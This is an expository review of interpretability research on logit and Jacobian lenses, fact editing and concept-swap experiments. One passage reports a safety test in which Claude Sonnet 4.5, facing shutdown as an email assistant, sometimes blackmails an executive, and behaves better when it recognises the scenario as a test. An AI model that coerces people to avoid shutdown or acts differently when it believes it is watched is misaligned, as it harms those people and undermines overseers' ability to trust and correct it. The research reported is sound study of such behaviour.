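
The trained embedding of each subject turned out to be approximately a sum of vectors, one for each of its answers. The MLP layer only had to select the answer for the relation in the question. A single unit can do this kind of selection for a number x that belongs to one of the answers:

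output = max(0, x + Kq − K)

Here q is 1 if the question asks for that relation and 0 otherwise, and K is a number larger than any x. With x = 0.8 and K = 10, the output is 0.8 when q is 1 and 0 when q is 0. The unit needs no information about the subject.

To check that the trained MLP worked like this, the researchers froze it, replaced all the facts with new random ones, and calculated subject embeddings that encoded the new answers. The frozen MLP got many of the new answers right, so it had learned to select answers encoded in the embeddings rather than memorising the original facts.

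A control experiment kept the subject embeddings fixed at random values throughout training, so the facts had to be stored in the other weights. The model could still memorise all the facts, but for 16 relations it needed vectors of at least 512 numbers, compared with 128 when the embeddings were trained. The same architecture can therefore store facts in different places, depending on which parts are trained.

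In models that were too small to hold all the facts, between 78 and 84 per cent of errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37 per cent expected by chance. Such errors should occur if the embedding holds all of a subject's answers at once and the model fails to select the right one. A decoded list that contains several of a subject's attributes is also consistent with this explanation.

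The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. The researchers trained linear maps to decode attributes of people from each layer of five language models. The mean reciprocal rank of the right answer was 0.44 at the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. The input embedding contains only the last piece of the name, so much of the 0.44 probably comes from guesses based on that piece and on which answers are common overall. The researchers note that they tested the causal mechanism only in the small models.

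The theory is compatible with the sports experiment. The paper that proposes it suggests that for names of several tokens, the sum of answers may form in intermediate layers instead of in the embeddings. Early MLP layers could then look up the attributes of Alex Smith, and later components could select the sport. But the theory weakens the inference from a knockout, because removing the MLP from the one-layer model would destroy its recall even though the facts are in the embeddings.

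### Does a successful edit locate the fact?

If researchers change certain weights and the model then places the Colosseum in Paris, it seems natural to conclude that those weights stored its location. ROME, a well-known editing method, followed this logic. Its developers used causal interventions to find MLP layers that were important for recalling a fact, then edited the weights there. *Summing Up the Facts* recounts that they later scaled this approach to 10,000 facts.

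According to Geva and colleagues, a 2023 study by Peter Hase and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that one can change a fact by editing weights outside the places where localisation methods suggest it is stored. Geva's group takes this as a sign that researchers understand little about how models build factual predictions.

This result is less surprising given that each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose that early layers give "Rome" a logit of 3 and "Paris" a logit of 0. An editor then changes one neuron in a much later layer so that it activates for the Colosseum and adds 5 to the logit of "Paris". If these are the only two options, the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.88. The weights that produced "Rome" are unchanged, so the old answer could return when a differently worded question fails to activate the edited neuron. *Summing Up the Facts* mentions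 a similar criticism of ROME, that the method may just add a "loud" fact that drowns out the original.

Attempts to delete knowledge have the same problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

Oskin's edits show even more clearly that a place can be easy to edit without having stored anything relevant. In one edit, Oskin chose a unit in layer 6 and replaced its two detectors with new ones for "king" and "France". The unit then activated only in texts that mentioned both. Any other unit of the same kind would have worked, so the edit's success doesn't show where the model previously represented French kings.

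Readable words were also a poor guide to where an edit would have few side effects. Oskin edited existing units to promote a chosen token, scaled the edits to equal strength, and measured how much each one changed predictions where the unit was inactive. These side effects tended to be larger for units whose updates decoded to a nameable word (rank correlation +0.48) and smaller for units that were usually either fully on or fully off (−0.56).

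Oskin compared two vectors for making the model continue a text as if it had mentioned France: the embedding of the token "France", and the average difference between hidden states from texts with and without France. Without any edit, the KL divergence from the model's prediction after a real mention of France was 0.77. Adding the average difference at a middle layer reduced it to 0.45, and the model gave more probability to words such as "Paris" and "French". Adding the token's embedding in a late layer raised the divergence to between 13 and 30, because it mostly made the model output the word "France".

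## Does the model use the information that can be read?

Finding a word in a hidden state shows only a correlation. If "spider" is readable whenever a text describes a spider, the state carries information about spiders, but the layers that produce the answer may use information from somewhere else. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's summary of its work with the Jacobian lens, compares such unused content to a scoreboard, which records a game without affecting it.

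To test whether a model uses a readable word, researchers can replace that word in the model's state, leave the rest of the state alone, and check whether the answer changes to fit the new word. Removing whole layers or blocking attention is too coarse to test a single word. These replacement experiments show that models use many of the words a lens finds, especially in questions that take several steps. They have also revealed readable words that the model doesn't use for a given task, and information that affects the output but isn't readable.

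### Swapping one word for another

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two words inside a running model. They take the Jacobian lens's vectors for a source word and a target word, v_s and v_t, and set them side by side in a matrix V. They then work out how much of each vector the hidden state h contains, exchange the two amounts, and let the remaining layers run:

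c = V† h

h_new = h + V (c_swapped − c)

V†, the pseudo-inverse of V, gives the two amounts whose combination comes closest to h. The researchers usually make this edit at every token position and in a band of middle layers.

In a toy example, the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the hidden state is (3.3, 0.4, 5). This state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant", since 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.3, 0.4, 0). Swapping the amounts gives 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", which changes the state to (2.3, 2.4, 5). The 5, which stands for everything else in the state, stays the same.

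The example also shows why the method doesn't exchange the two words' lens scores. The dot product of the original state with the "ant" vector is 2.3, although the state contains only 0.5 units of "ant". The two vectors point in similar directions, so a large amount of "spider" raises the "ant" score too.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations, its top answer became "6". The edit did not directly specify the number 6, so the later layers apparently computed it from "ant".

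The same method works on plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". Since "morning" comes before the rhyme, the edit changed how the model prepared for the last word as well as the last word itself.

In another test, the model had to answer with a single letter, A or B. It had chosen A before, and the prompt stated that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although both prompts mentioned both strategies. Swapping this content between the versions reversed the model's choice each time.

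### Two-step questions

Researchers were looking for unspoken intermediate answers well before the Jacobian lens. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes the questions they use as chains of relations:

e₁ = r₀(e₀), e₂ = r₁(e₁)

For example, e₀ could be the song "Imagine", r₀ its performer, and r₁ that person's spouse. The bridge entity e₁ is then John Lennon, and the answer e₂ is Yoko Ono. A model may find the bridge first and then the answer, or it may have learned a direct link from the song to Yoko Ono. With a direct link, the model would not need the bridge, even if a lens could read it.

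Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested two reasoning steps separately on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first step, they tested whether the description "the singer of 'Superstition'" strengthened the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder. For the second, they tested whether stronger recall made the model use what it knew about his mother. For certain types of relation, more than 80 per cent of prompts showed signs of both steps, but on average the evidence was strong only for the first. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

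*Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) used the logit lens to look for the intermediate result and classified the errors on 200 two-step questions. In 36 per cent of the examples, the model stopped at the intermediate result. For instance, when asked for the head of state of a country it first had to identify, it answered "France" instead of "Emmanuel Macron". According to Gurnee and colleagues, the study also changed the model's answer by editing its states along the decoded directions, which makes it the closest forerunner of their swaps.

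*Hopping Too Late* (2024) proposed that early layers turn the state at "Imagine" into one that encodes John Lennon, middle layers carry this information to the end of the prompt, and later layers find his wife, Yoko Ono. If the state encodes Lennon only in a late layer, too few layers may remain to find Ono.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) uses this limit to explain why models combine facts much better when they write out their reasoning. Once the model has written the bridge entity's name, it can process that name from the first layer onwards. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was told to identify the bridge without writing it down, it still combined facts successfully only 6.1 per cent of the time. When it wrote out its reasoning, 96 per cent of the remaining failures came from naming the wrong bridge.

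Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps on 50 two-step prompts, each with a replacement chosen at random from the same category as the true intermediate. A swap succeeded if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the vectors of the logit lens or the tuned lens succeeded less often on all three models. When the team deleted the intermediate's direction instead, removing the Jacobian lens's version changed the output about twice as much on these questions.

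The success rates are high for such a specific prediction, since an edit that merely disrupted the model would rarely produce the one answer that fits the replacement. But the swap could also succeed without the model taking a second step. If the "spider" vector partly overlaps with the vector for "8", and the "ant" vector with the one for "6", swapping the animal vectors also partly swaps the answers.

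The researchers tested this by swapping either the intermediate or the answer at different depths. If the intermediate worked only through a hidden answer component, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier (median). This result also counts against the explanation that a general "French" direction and a "capital city" direction add up to "Paris" without France being a separate step, because swapping France and swapping Paris should then work about equally well at any given layer. However, the comparison leaves out the failed trials, and some of those questions may have relied on a direct link.

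Longer chains show the same order. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking on Opus 4.5 at around layer 71, on a scale where the last layer is 100. The next intermediate, 42, reached the top about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers. In separate experiments that copied states between runs, each value affected the answer at about the depth where the lens had found it.

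### One edit for many questions

If the later layers share one representation of France, rather than keeping a separate copy for each type of question, the same edit should change every answer that depends on the country. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts that asked for the capital, the language and the continent, and the model gave China's. Anthropic adds that the model answered "Yuan" when asked about the currency.

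The results were much less clear-cut in the full test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 word pairs per question. The same swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent. Doubling its strength raised this to 101, or 53 per cent.

Swaps failed mostly where the original word was only weakly present, as measured by the cosine between the hidden state and the word's lens vector. This cosine was highest for countries, which were the easiest to swap, and lowest for number words, which rarely swapped successfully. The model may process small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them along directions that differ from those of the tokens. In the second case, the edit would leave most of the original number in place. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

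In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the Jacobian lens to models that accept images and edited intermediate concepts in questions about pictures. The edits redirected answers that required several steps of reasoning. Their effects generally grew when each concept was represented by a larger set of tokens instead of its name alone, which supports the idea that a single token captures a concept only partly.

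### Is the lens bound to find causal directions?

The Jacobian lens selects directions that make the model more likely to produce a word, so it may be unsurprising that editing them changes the output. A direction the lens cannot read might represent the same concept and affect the answer just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues derived concept vectors without the lens and compared the readable part of each with the rest.

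The researchers first tested naming by asking Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every token position, the model reported rugby. To compare the readable component of a concept's vector with the remainder, they recorded the model's state just before it responded to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the resulting vector with a sum of up to 16 lens vectors, all with positive weights. This sum, the readable component, held a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, so the researchers rescaled it and the remainder to equal strength before swapping either one.

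The lens was designed for naming words, so the second test used 90 two-step questions. For each intermediate answer, such as China, the researchers collected prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different things about it. They averaged the hidden states for each intermediate answer and subtracted the average over all of them. In this test, the readable component used up to 25 lens vectors and held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

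| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item: target in the top five (%) | Two-step question: target answer ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 88 | 60 |
| Readable component of the independent vector | 59 | 61 |
| The remaining component | 5 | 28 |
| The remaining component, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 0 | 6 |

In the last row, the researchers kept the readable content at its original value in every layer to stop later layers from turning the inserted concept back into a readable form. The success rate on two-step questions fell from 28 to 6 per cent, so most of the unreadable component's effect had come from later layers converting it into words that the lens can read.

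These results answer the objection fairly well, because the researchers made the vectors by taking ordinary averages of hidden states and used the lens only to split them. The results don't show that the model ignores the other 85 to 94 per cent of a concept's vector. The model may use that part for tasks the researchers did not test, or that part may come from the prompts used to build the average and have little to do with the concept.

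A further experiment shows that a lens vector does more than push the model to say a word. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added the vector for "lightning" while it was reading the question. The model did not say "lightning" until the point in its reply where it had to name the thought.

Swaps show that the model responds to a readable concept that researchers insert, but they don't show that it normally needs such concepts. To test this, the team removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, except those of words that the model was likely to say next. When they did this across the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero. Performance barely dropped on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than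 those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. With the vectors removed, the model did much better on school mathematics problems if it could write out its steps, which fits the earlier finding that a written bridge helps.

Removing the directions for selected words can also change behaviour in an open-ended situation. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. While the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for such words reduced the share of responses that called the scenario a test from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This suggests that recognising the test had restrained the model in some cases. But the edit also made it harder for the model to write words such as "fake", so part of the effect may come from changes in its written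 reasoning rather than in what it had silently recognised.

### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

Whether a readable word matters can depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude short passages in languages that the text never named, and swapped the language's name for another, such as "Spanish" for "French":

| Task after a Spanish passage | Before the swap | After the swap |
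|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the passage's language, such as "Spanish", was readable about equally often in every kind of task. The swap changed nearly all the answers that required naming the language or reasoning about it, but had little effect on continuing the text or detecting a foreign sentence. *J-Space* concludes that the model has two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for explicit report and flexible reasoning.

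The experiment shows only that continuation doesn't depend on the language label at the question's tokens, because the researchers made the swap only there. When Claude continues the passage, it can still attend to the Spanish words, whose hidden states the edit did not change. The model could be using a similar label at those words, and a swap there would test this.

Conversely, the model can use information that the lens doesn't show. Claude continued a passage that had line breaks at a regular width, and it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of the width. Yet the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt.

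When the researchers asked how long the lines were, the model answered "46", and numbers were among the top three lens tokens at 20 positions. Swapping all numbers in the forties for the corresponding ones in the sixties changed the answer to "65". The researchers also asked for the first letter of the number, so the model needed the count but did not have to output it. Numbers now appeared at more positions, and the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". Results for 11 passages followed this pattern.

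The swap had no effect on the line breaks, but this adds little evidence because there were hardly any readable numbers to swap. More importantly, the model placed the breaks correctly while the numbers were missing from the lens output. It evidently holds the width in another form and converts it into a readable number when a question requires one.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) compare such cases with human perception, where a visual illusion can affect what people report seeing but not necessarily how they move their hands. They also point to earlier Anthropic work in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used. A readable word may likewise reflect how the model describes a task rather than how it performs it.

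### Letter counts that don't reach the answer

Models also get questions wrong when their hidden states seem to contain the answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on questions such as how many times "i" occurs in "distribution". The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score about 33 per cent, and most models did little better. Qwen and Gemma usually answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

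Linear probes did much better. They recovered the right count at the last token of the word more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers, including on prompts that the model answered wrongly. The test words did not appear in the probes' training data. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information seems to get lost on the way.

Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the correct answer and then fail to output it. The probe results support a weaker claim, because a probe could do part of the counting itself from the word's spelling, even if the model never computed the count.

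To see what happens to the correct answer, the researchers applied the logit lens to prompts that the model got wrong and followed the gap between two probabilities:

gap = P(the model's answer) − P(correct answer)

The gap widened mainly in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP layer added about 4 percentage points, the final attention heads 9 and the final MLP layer 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the increase, about 7.5 points, came from the final MLP layer. The researchers think these late components suppress the right count in favour of a simple guessing strategy.

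The gap between the probabilities of the wrong and correct answers can also widen without suppression of the correct one. Suppose that in a late layer the logit lens gives the wrong answer "1" a probability of 0.02 and the correct answer "2" a probability of 0.01, with the rest spread over other words. If the final layer only concentrates the distribution on plausible answers, these may rise to 0.50 and 0.25. The gap grows from 0.01 to 0.25, even though the correct answer becomes 25 times as likely. Studying only examples that the model answers wrongly also guarantees that the gap ends up positive.

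Activation patching provides some evidence that doesn't depend on this gap. The researchers copied the output of individual heads from a prompt that the model answered correctly into a run with a different word or letter. Patching one head in Qwen's final layer moved the model further from the correct answer, by 10 to 15 per cent of the difference between the two runs, so that head does seem to push the model away from the right count. Larger models and versions trained to follow instructions showed similar patterns, but none of the models had more than 9 billion parameters.

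### Visual details that don't reach the answer

When a vision-language model calls a red traffic light green, it may have failed to encode the colour or encoded it without using it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each happens in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They asked about the colour, material or shape of an object in about 6,000 photographs.

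Their method applies the logit lens to the image patches that cover the object. At each patch and layer, it computes the share of competing words that rank below the correct one. If the correct word is "red" and it ranks 40th, while "green" ranks 25th, "blue" 300th and "yellow" 900th, the score is 2/3. The correct word can therefore score well without ranking near the top of the whole vocabulary. The patches come before the question in the input, so their states cannot contain information from its wording.

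A small classifier then combines the scores from all layers to predict whether the attribute is present. Another classifier checks for evidence of the object. In the best combination, a correct pairing of object and attribute scored higher than an incorrect one about 95 per cent of the time for LLaVA and 91 per cent for Qwen. The classifiers still found evidence for both the object and the right attribute in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's.

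Some of these detections could be false alarms, so the researchers also calculated a lower limit. Let m be the true share of errors in which the evidence is missing, and let q be the rate at which the classifiers correctly report missing evidence. The share of errors that they report as missing must then be at least m × q, which gives

m ≤ reported share / q

The researchers estimated q cautiously by adding noise to the object in each image and measuring how often the classifiers no longer found the evidence. For LLaVA, the reported share was 15.6 per cent, and the published limit implies a q of about 0.69. At most 22.5 per cent of errors could be due to missing evidence, so in at least 77.5 per cent the model had the evidence but failed to use it. The corresponding minimum for Qwen was 61.0 per cent. Both limits assume that the classifiers find no evidence in the noisy images at most as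 often as they would if the evidence were absent.

The method uses object locations that people marked in the image, whereas the model has to find the object itself. Many of these errors may therefore occur because the model attends to the wrong place. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by increasing attention from the text tokens to the object's patches. The change corrected 25.2 per cent of errors where the classifiers had found the evidence, compared with 12 per cent where they had not. Errors with readable evidence were about twice as likely to be corrected, but about three quarters of them remained.

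## What does a vocabulary projection miss, and when does it mislead?

A vocabulary projection returns a ranked list of tokens for any vector, even if no token can express what the vector encodes. The list can therefore omit information that is present in the vector, or include a word that suggests to a reader an idea the model has not computed.

### One word at a time

A lens can show a name of several tokens only in pieces, like the "phot" of "photosynthesis". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, prompt injection (text planted in a document to make a model follow an attacker's instructions) appears as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Other concepts may slightly raise the scores of many tokens without making any stand out, even if the model stores each concept along a single direction.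 Gurnee and colleagues think this explains some of their failed swaps. The template lens and the Entity Lens can recover longer names, but neither provides a direction for every possible phrase.

A list also doesn't show how its words fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a state about the number of legs on a spider, or from one about eight spiders with long legs.

A vocabulary projection can show a model's intermediate results without showing how the model combines them. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies models that reason by feeding their last hidden state back in as the next input, instead of writing out words. In one problem, the model must work out how long it takes to finish 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. At successive steps, the projection ranks 30, 40 and 70 at or near the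 top, which are the right intermediate results and the right total. But the lists rarely contain operators such as "plus", so they don't show that the model adds 30 and 40. The same three numbers would also fit 70 − 40 = 30. Dilgren and Wiegreffe have to propose the equation themselves and then test it.

### How much of the state do the words cover?

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how much of a hidden state a short list of words can account for. They approximated each state h in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a sum of K lens vectors with positive weights:

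h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_K v_K

K was the number of lens vectors after which adding another improved the fit no more than a random direction would. In the first third of the layers, K was close to zero. In the middle layers, the median K levelled off at about 25. Together, these vectors never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what K random directions explained.

Several vectors can represent one idea together, so 25 active vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas. When the model processed lists of unrelated words, only one or two of the words were readable at any single layer.

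The 10 per cent limit applies only to short lists of lens vectors. There are more lens vectors than numbers in the hidden state, so an unlimited sum of them could rebuild almost any state. Lens vectors can also matter a lot while accounting for little of the variance, since removing the ten most active ones cut accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. The other 90 per cent of the variance may include syntax, bookkeeping and concepts that no single token names.

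Some of it may also lie along directions that barely affect the logits. Suppose a hidden state has a fourth number, and W_U has an entry of 0.01 for "Paris" in that place and 0 for every other token. Raising the number by 10 then adds only 0.1 to the logit of "Paris". But attention heads and MLP layers multiply the state by their own matrices, where an entry of 2 in that place would turn the same increase into a change of 20. Nicola Cancedda (2024) calls content in such low-effect directions "dark signals". If W_U had the same entry there for every token, all the logits would rise equally and the softmax would cancel the change.

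Information can even be present in the logits without appearing in the top few words. *What do your logits know?* asked three vision-language models to say in one word whether a picture contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. Linear probes on the hidden states recovered nearly everything about the scene, including the colours of objects that the question didn't mention. The final logits of "Yes" and "No" mainly revealed things that could change the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. Probes given more of the highest logits could also recover the sphere's material and size. These details were in the pattern of scores across many tokens, so a person who reads only the top few words would miss them.

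### Vectors that steer a model but don't decode

A task vector makes a model perform a task, such as naming capitals, without any examples in the prompt. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, computed such vectors from the states at the last token of prompts with and without worked examples, and added them to new runs:

task vector = mean(h with examples) − mean(h without examples)

h_new = h + α × task vector

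The study covered 12 tasks, each with eight differently worded prompts, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Steering counted as successful if its average accuracy exceeded 10 per cent at the best layer and strength α. The answer counted as readable if, at the best layer, the logit lens had it in the top ten for more than 10 per cent of questions. The 72 combinations of task and model came out as follows:

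| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected to find readable answers where steering failed, but more often steering worked where the answer was not readable. In the most extreme case, steering made the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B give the correct first letter of a word 96 per cent of the time, while the lens score was 4.7 per cent.

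The comparison is less direct than it looks because the lens was applied without the task vector. The lens tested whether the answer was already present in the unsteered model, but a vector that supplies a missing instruction should produce answers that were not there before.

Differences in scoring may also have widened the gap. The steering test accepted the answer anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens test looked for one particular token at one position. The model may have begun with another token, or written "Paris" with a leading space when the lens test expected it without one. For capitals, steering the base version of Llama-3.1-8B reached 88 per cent, but the lens score peaked at 5.6 per cent in layer 32, the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own prediction. Even on steered runs, the lens score did not exceed 7.8 per cent at any layer, which is hard to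 explain without the difference in scoring.

The projections of the task vectors themselves are better evidence. Vectors that steered with more than 90 per cent accuracy decoded to fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". On average, at most 3.5 per cent of a vector's top 50 tokens matched any correct answer to its task. The vector for the first-letter task was a partial exception, because in the base Llama model about 82 per cent of the vector's top tokens were single characters, the right kind of answer.

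These vectors worked best in early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable. Nadaf tried to correct for this with a simplified tuned lens that rescales and shifts each number separately. It made only 1 of 14 unreadable cases readable, by a slightly broader count than the table's. But this lens can't mix numbers, so it couldn't undo even the swap of two numbers in the earlier toy example. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work in which task vectors decoded to meaningful words. A Jacobian lens might therefore read some of the vectors that looked like noise here.

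A small neural network trained as a probe recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases in the table. To check that the probe had not just learned which answers are common, Nadaf trained a second one on the same states with shuffled answers. For the colours of objects, the first probe ranked the right colour in its top ten 82 to 88 per cent of the time, but the second did so 88 to 99 per cent of the time, because there are so few colours that a top ten covers most of them. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the first probe scored 91 per cent and the second 35 per cent, so those states did contain the answer.

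### Words that appear for the wrong reason

Common words dominate some early readings. Using the tuned lens, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first in more than 75 per cent of readings from the first layer of Pythia-6.9B. These tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions, and about 80 per cent of such early readings had changed by the last layer. The most frequent token still dominated when another lens was trained with 1,000 times fewer updates on it. A simple imbalance in training is therefore an unlikely cause, but the lens's constant b could still produce these words.

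A word can also count as a hit when it is only related to what the state represents. In the earlier list experiment, "whale" appeared after "shark" alone, although the state may have represented only sea animals in general.

The form of a token can cause both false hits and false misses. False hits can occur when different answers share a first token, such as "University". Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, dropped 46 of 400 test items because two of the possible answers began with the same token. False misses can occur when the search omits a token's leading space. In another check, searching for language names such as "Spanish" without the leading space gave 0 hits out of 36, while including it gave 10.

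A word can also rank high because it appears in the prompt. In Mazaheri's main test, Qwen3.6-27B reads a passage and a table that assigns a letter to each of several languages. Some versions of the question require the model to identify the passage's language, and others don't. The Jacobian lens ranked the language's name higher when the model needed it. When the table appeared only in the versions that required identifying the language, this difference grew by 26 per cent, because only those prompts contained the name. Printing the same table in every version solved the problem.

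Striking examples are easy to find among thousands of lists, but they show only that a readable step can occur, not that it usually does. Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens's middle-layer lists usually make sense to them, but they have not measured how often the lists don't. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that earlier studies of latent reasoning decoded complete solutions in only a few cases and looked only at correct answers.

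### How likely is a hit by chance?

The more lists a researcher searches, the more likely a chance hit becomes. Suppose someone looks for one word among the top ten tokens at each of 40 layers. These lists have 400 entries in total, so for a word drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens,

P(hit) ≤ 40 × 10 / 50,000 = 0.008

The chance is at most 0.8 per cent for one spelling at one position. Accepting any of five spellings raises that limit to 4 per cent, and searching 20 positions for a single spelling raises it to 16 per cent.

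Researchers don't usually look for random words, either. Suppose that "city" has a 5 per cent chance of being in the top ten at any given layer when a model reads about travel. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one hit would be

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87

Neighbouring layers produce similar lists, so the real figure would be between 5 and 87 per cent. Even 5 per cent is more than six times the limit for a random word.

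A baseline needs words that match the target in frequency and topic. To test whether "Rome" can be read from the hidden state at "the Colosseum", one could count how often "Athens" and "Milan" appear in the same projected word lists. If they appear nearly as often as "Rome", the state may represent little more than the general idea of an old European city.

The six-task comparison of lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also counts a hit if the target appears at any layer. The rule is the same for every lens, but a lens whose lists change more from layer to layer gets more chances to hit the target. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and scoring it on another would remove this advantage.

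### Numbers that depend on the measure

Some quantities that researchers could compute from a Jacobian lens don't describe what the model does. Mazaheri shows this by imagining a network whose hidden state at each layer ℓ is a_ℓ times as large. Every layer normalises its input before using it, so with suitable changes to the weights the network still computes the same function. Its Jacobian, however, becomes

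J_new = (a_final / a_ℓ) J

If the state at layer 10 doubles and the final state stays the same, every entry of J at layer 10 halves. The product of J and the hidden state doesn't change, so the lens returns the same words. But a researcher who compared the size of J across layers would conclude that layer 10 had lost half its influence, even though the model's behaviour hadn't changed. Rescaling doesn't affect the angles between lens vectors at the same layer.

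Mazaheri checked the formula by doubling the hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B from layer 20 onwards. As predicted, the average diagonal entry of J doubled at layer 19 and stayed the same at layer 20, while no logit changed by more than 0.000014. A standard transformer has no adjustable factor on its residual stream that could produce this rescaling, but the argument requires only that a network rescaled this way would compute the same function as the original.

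A word's rank in the lens also doesn't measure how much the word contributes to the hidden state. On Qwen3.6-27B, Mazaheri approximated hidden states as sums of up to 25 lens vectors and compared each target word's weight in the sum with its lens rank. The rank correlation was only 0.24. One word was in the sum despite ranking 13,332nd, while another ranked third but was left out because of overlap with similar words. For example, once "spider" is in the sum, "ant" may add almost nothing, even though both score highly in the lens.

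The scale used for ranks can matter as much. If ranks run from 0 to 1 across Qwen's 248,320 tokens, first place and 25th place differ by 0.0001. The benefit of needing the language peaked at layer 26 on that scale, but at layer 41 on a logarithmic scale, which separates the top ranks, so a claim about where a concept becomes readable should hold on more than one scale.

### What a sound claim needs

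Each control below rules out a different explanation for a readable word:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Score a sample chosen in advance, including prompts the model gets wrong | The examples are unusual |
| Search the same lists for words of similar frequency and topic | Any common or related word would appear |
| Choose the layer and position on separate prompts | The hit comes from searching many lists |
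| Check leading spaces and shared first pieces | The score credits the wrong answer or misses the right one |
| Keep the printed words the same in all conditions | The word comes from the prompt |
| Shuffle the answers when training a decoder | The decoder has learned the answers itself |
| Change a fact in the prompt and predict the new reading | The word would appear whatever the text said |
| Swap or remove the word's direction and measure the output | The model doesn't use the readable content |

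Dilgren and Wiegreffe combine several of these, starting by cutting the models' hidden reasoning short. On two sets of logic problems, the models nearly always gave the same answer without any reasoning steps, so the researchers did not try to interpret the steps there.

On school mathematics, the answers did depend on the hidden steps. The researchers searched the top-ten lists for the numbers in a known solution, in order, and also accepted numbers from the question. They found a complete solution for 65 to 93 per cent of correct answers, depending on the model, and for 24 to 36 per cent of wrong ones. As a baseline, they searched for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps, and found at least one in 2 to 8 per cent of cases.

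This baseline may be too easy to beat. The search starts from the final answer, which is always present when the model is right. A solution to another problem usually ends in a different number, so it fails immediately. Comparing against wrong solutions that end in the right number would be a stricter test.

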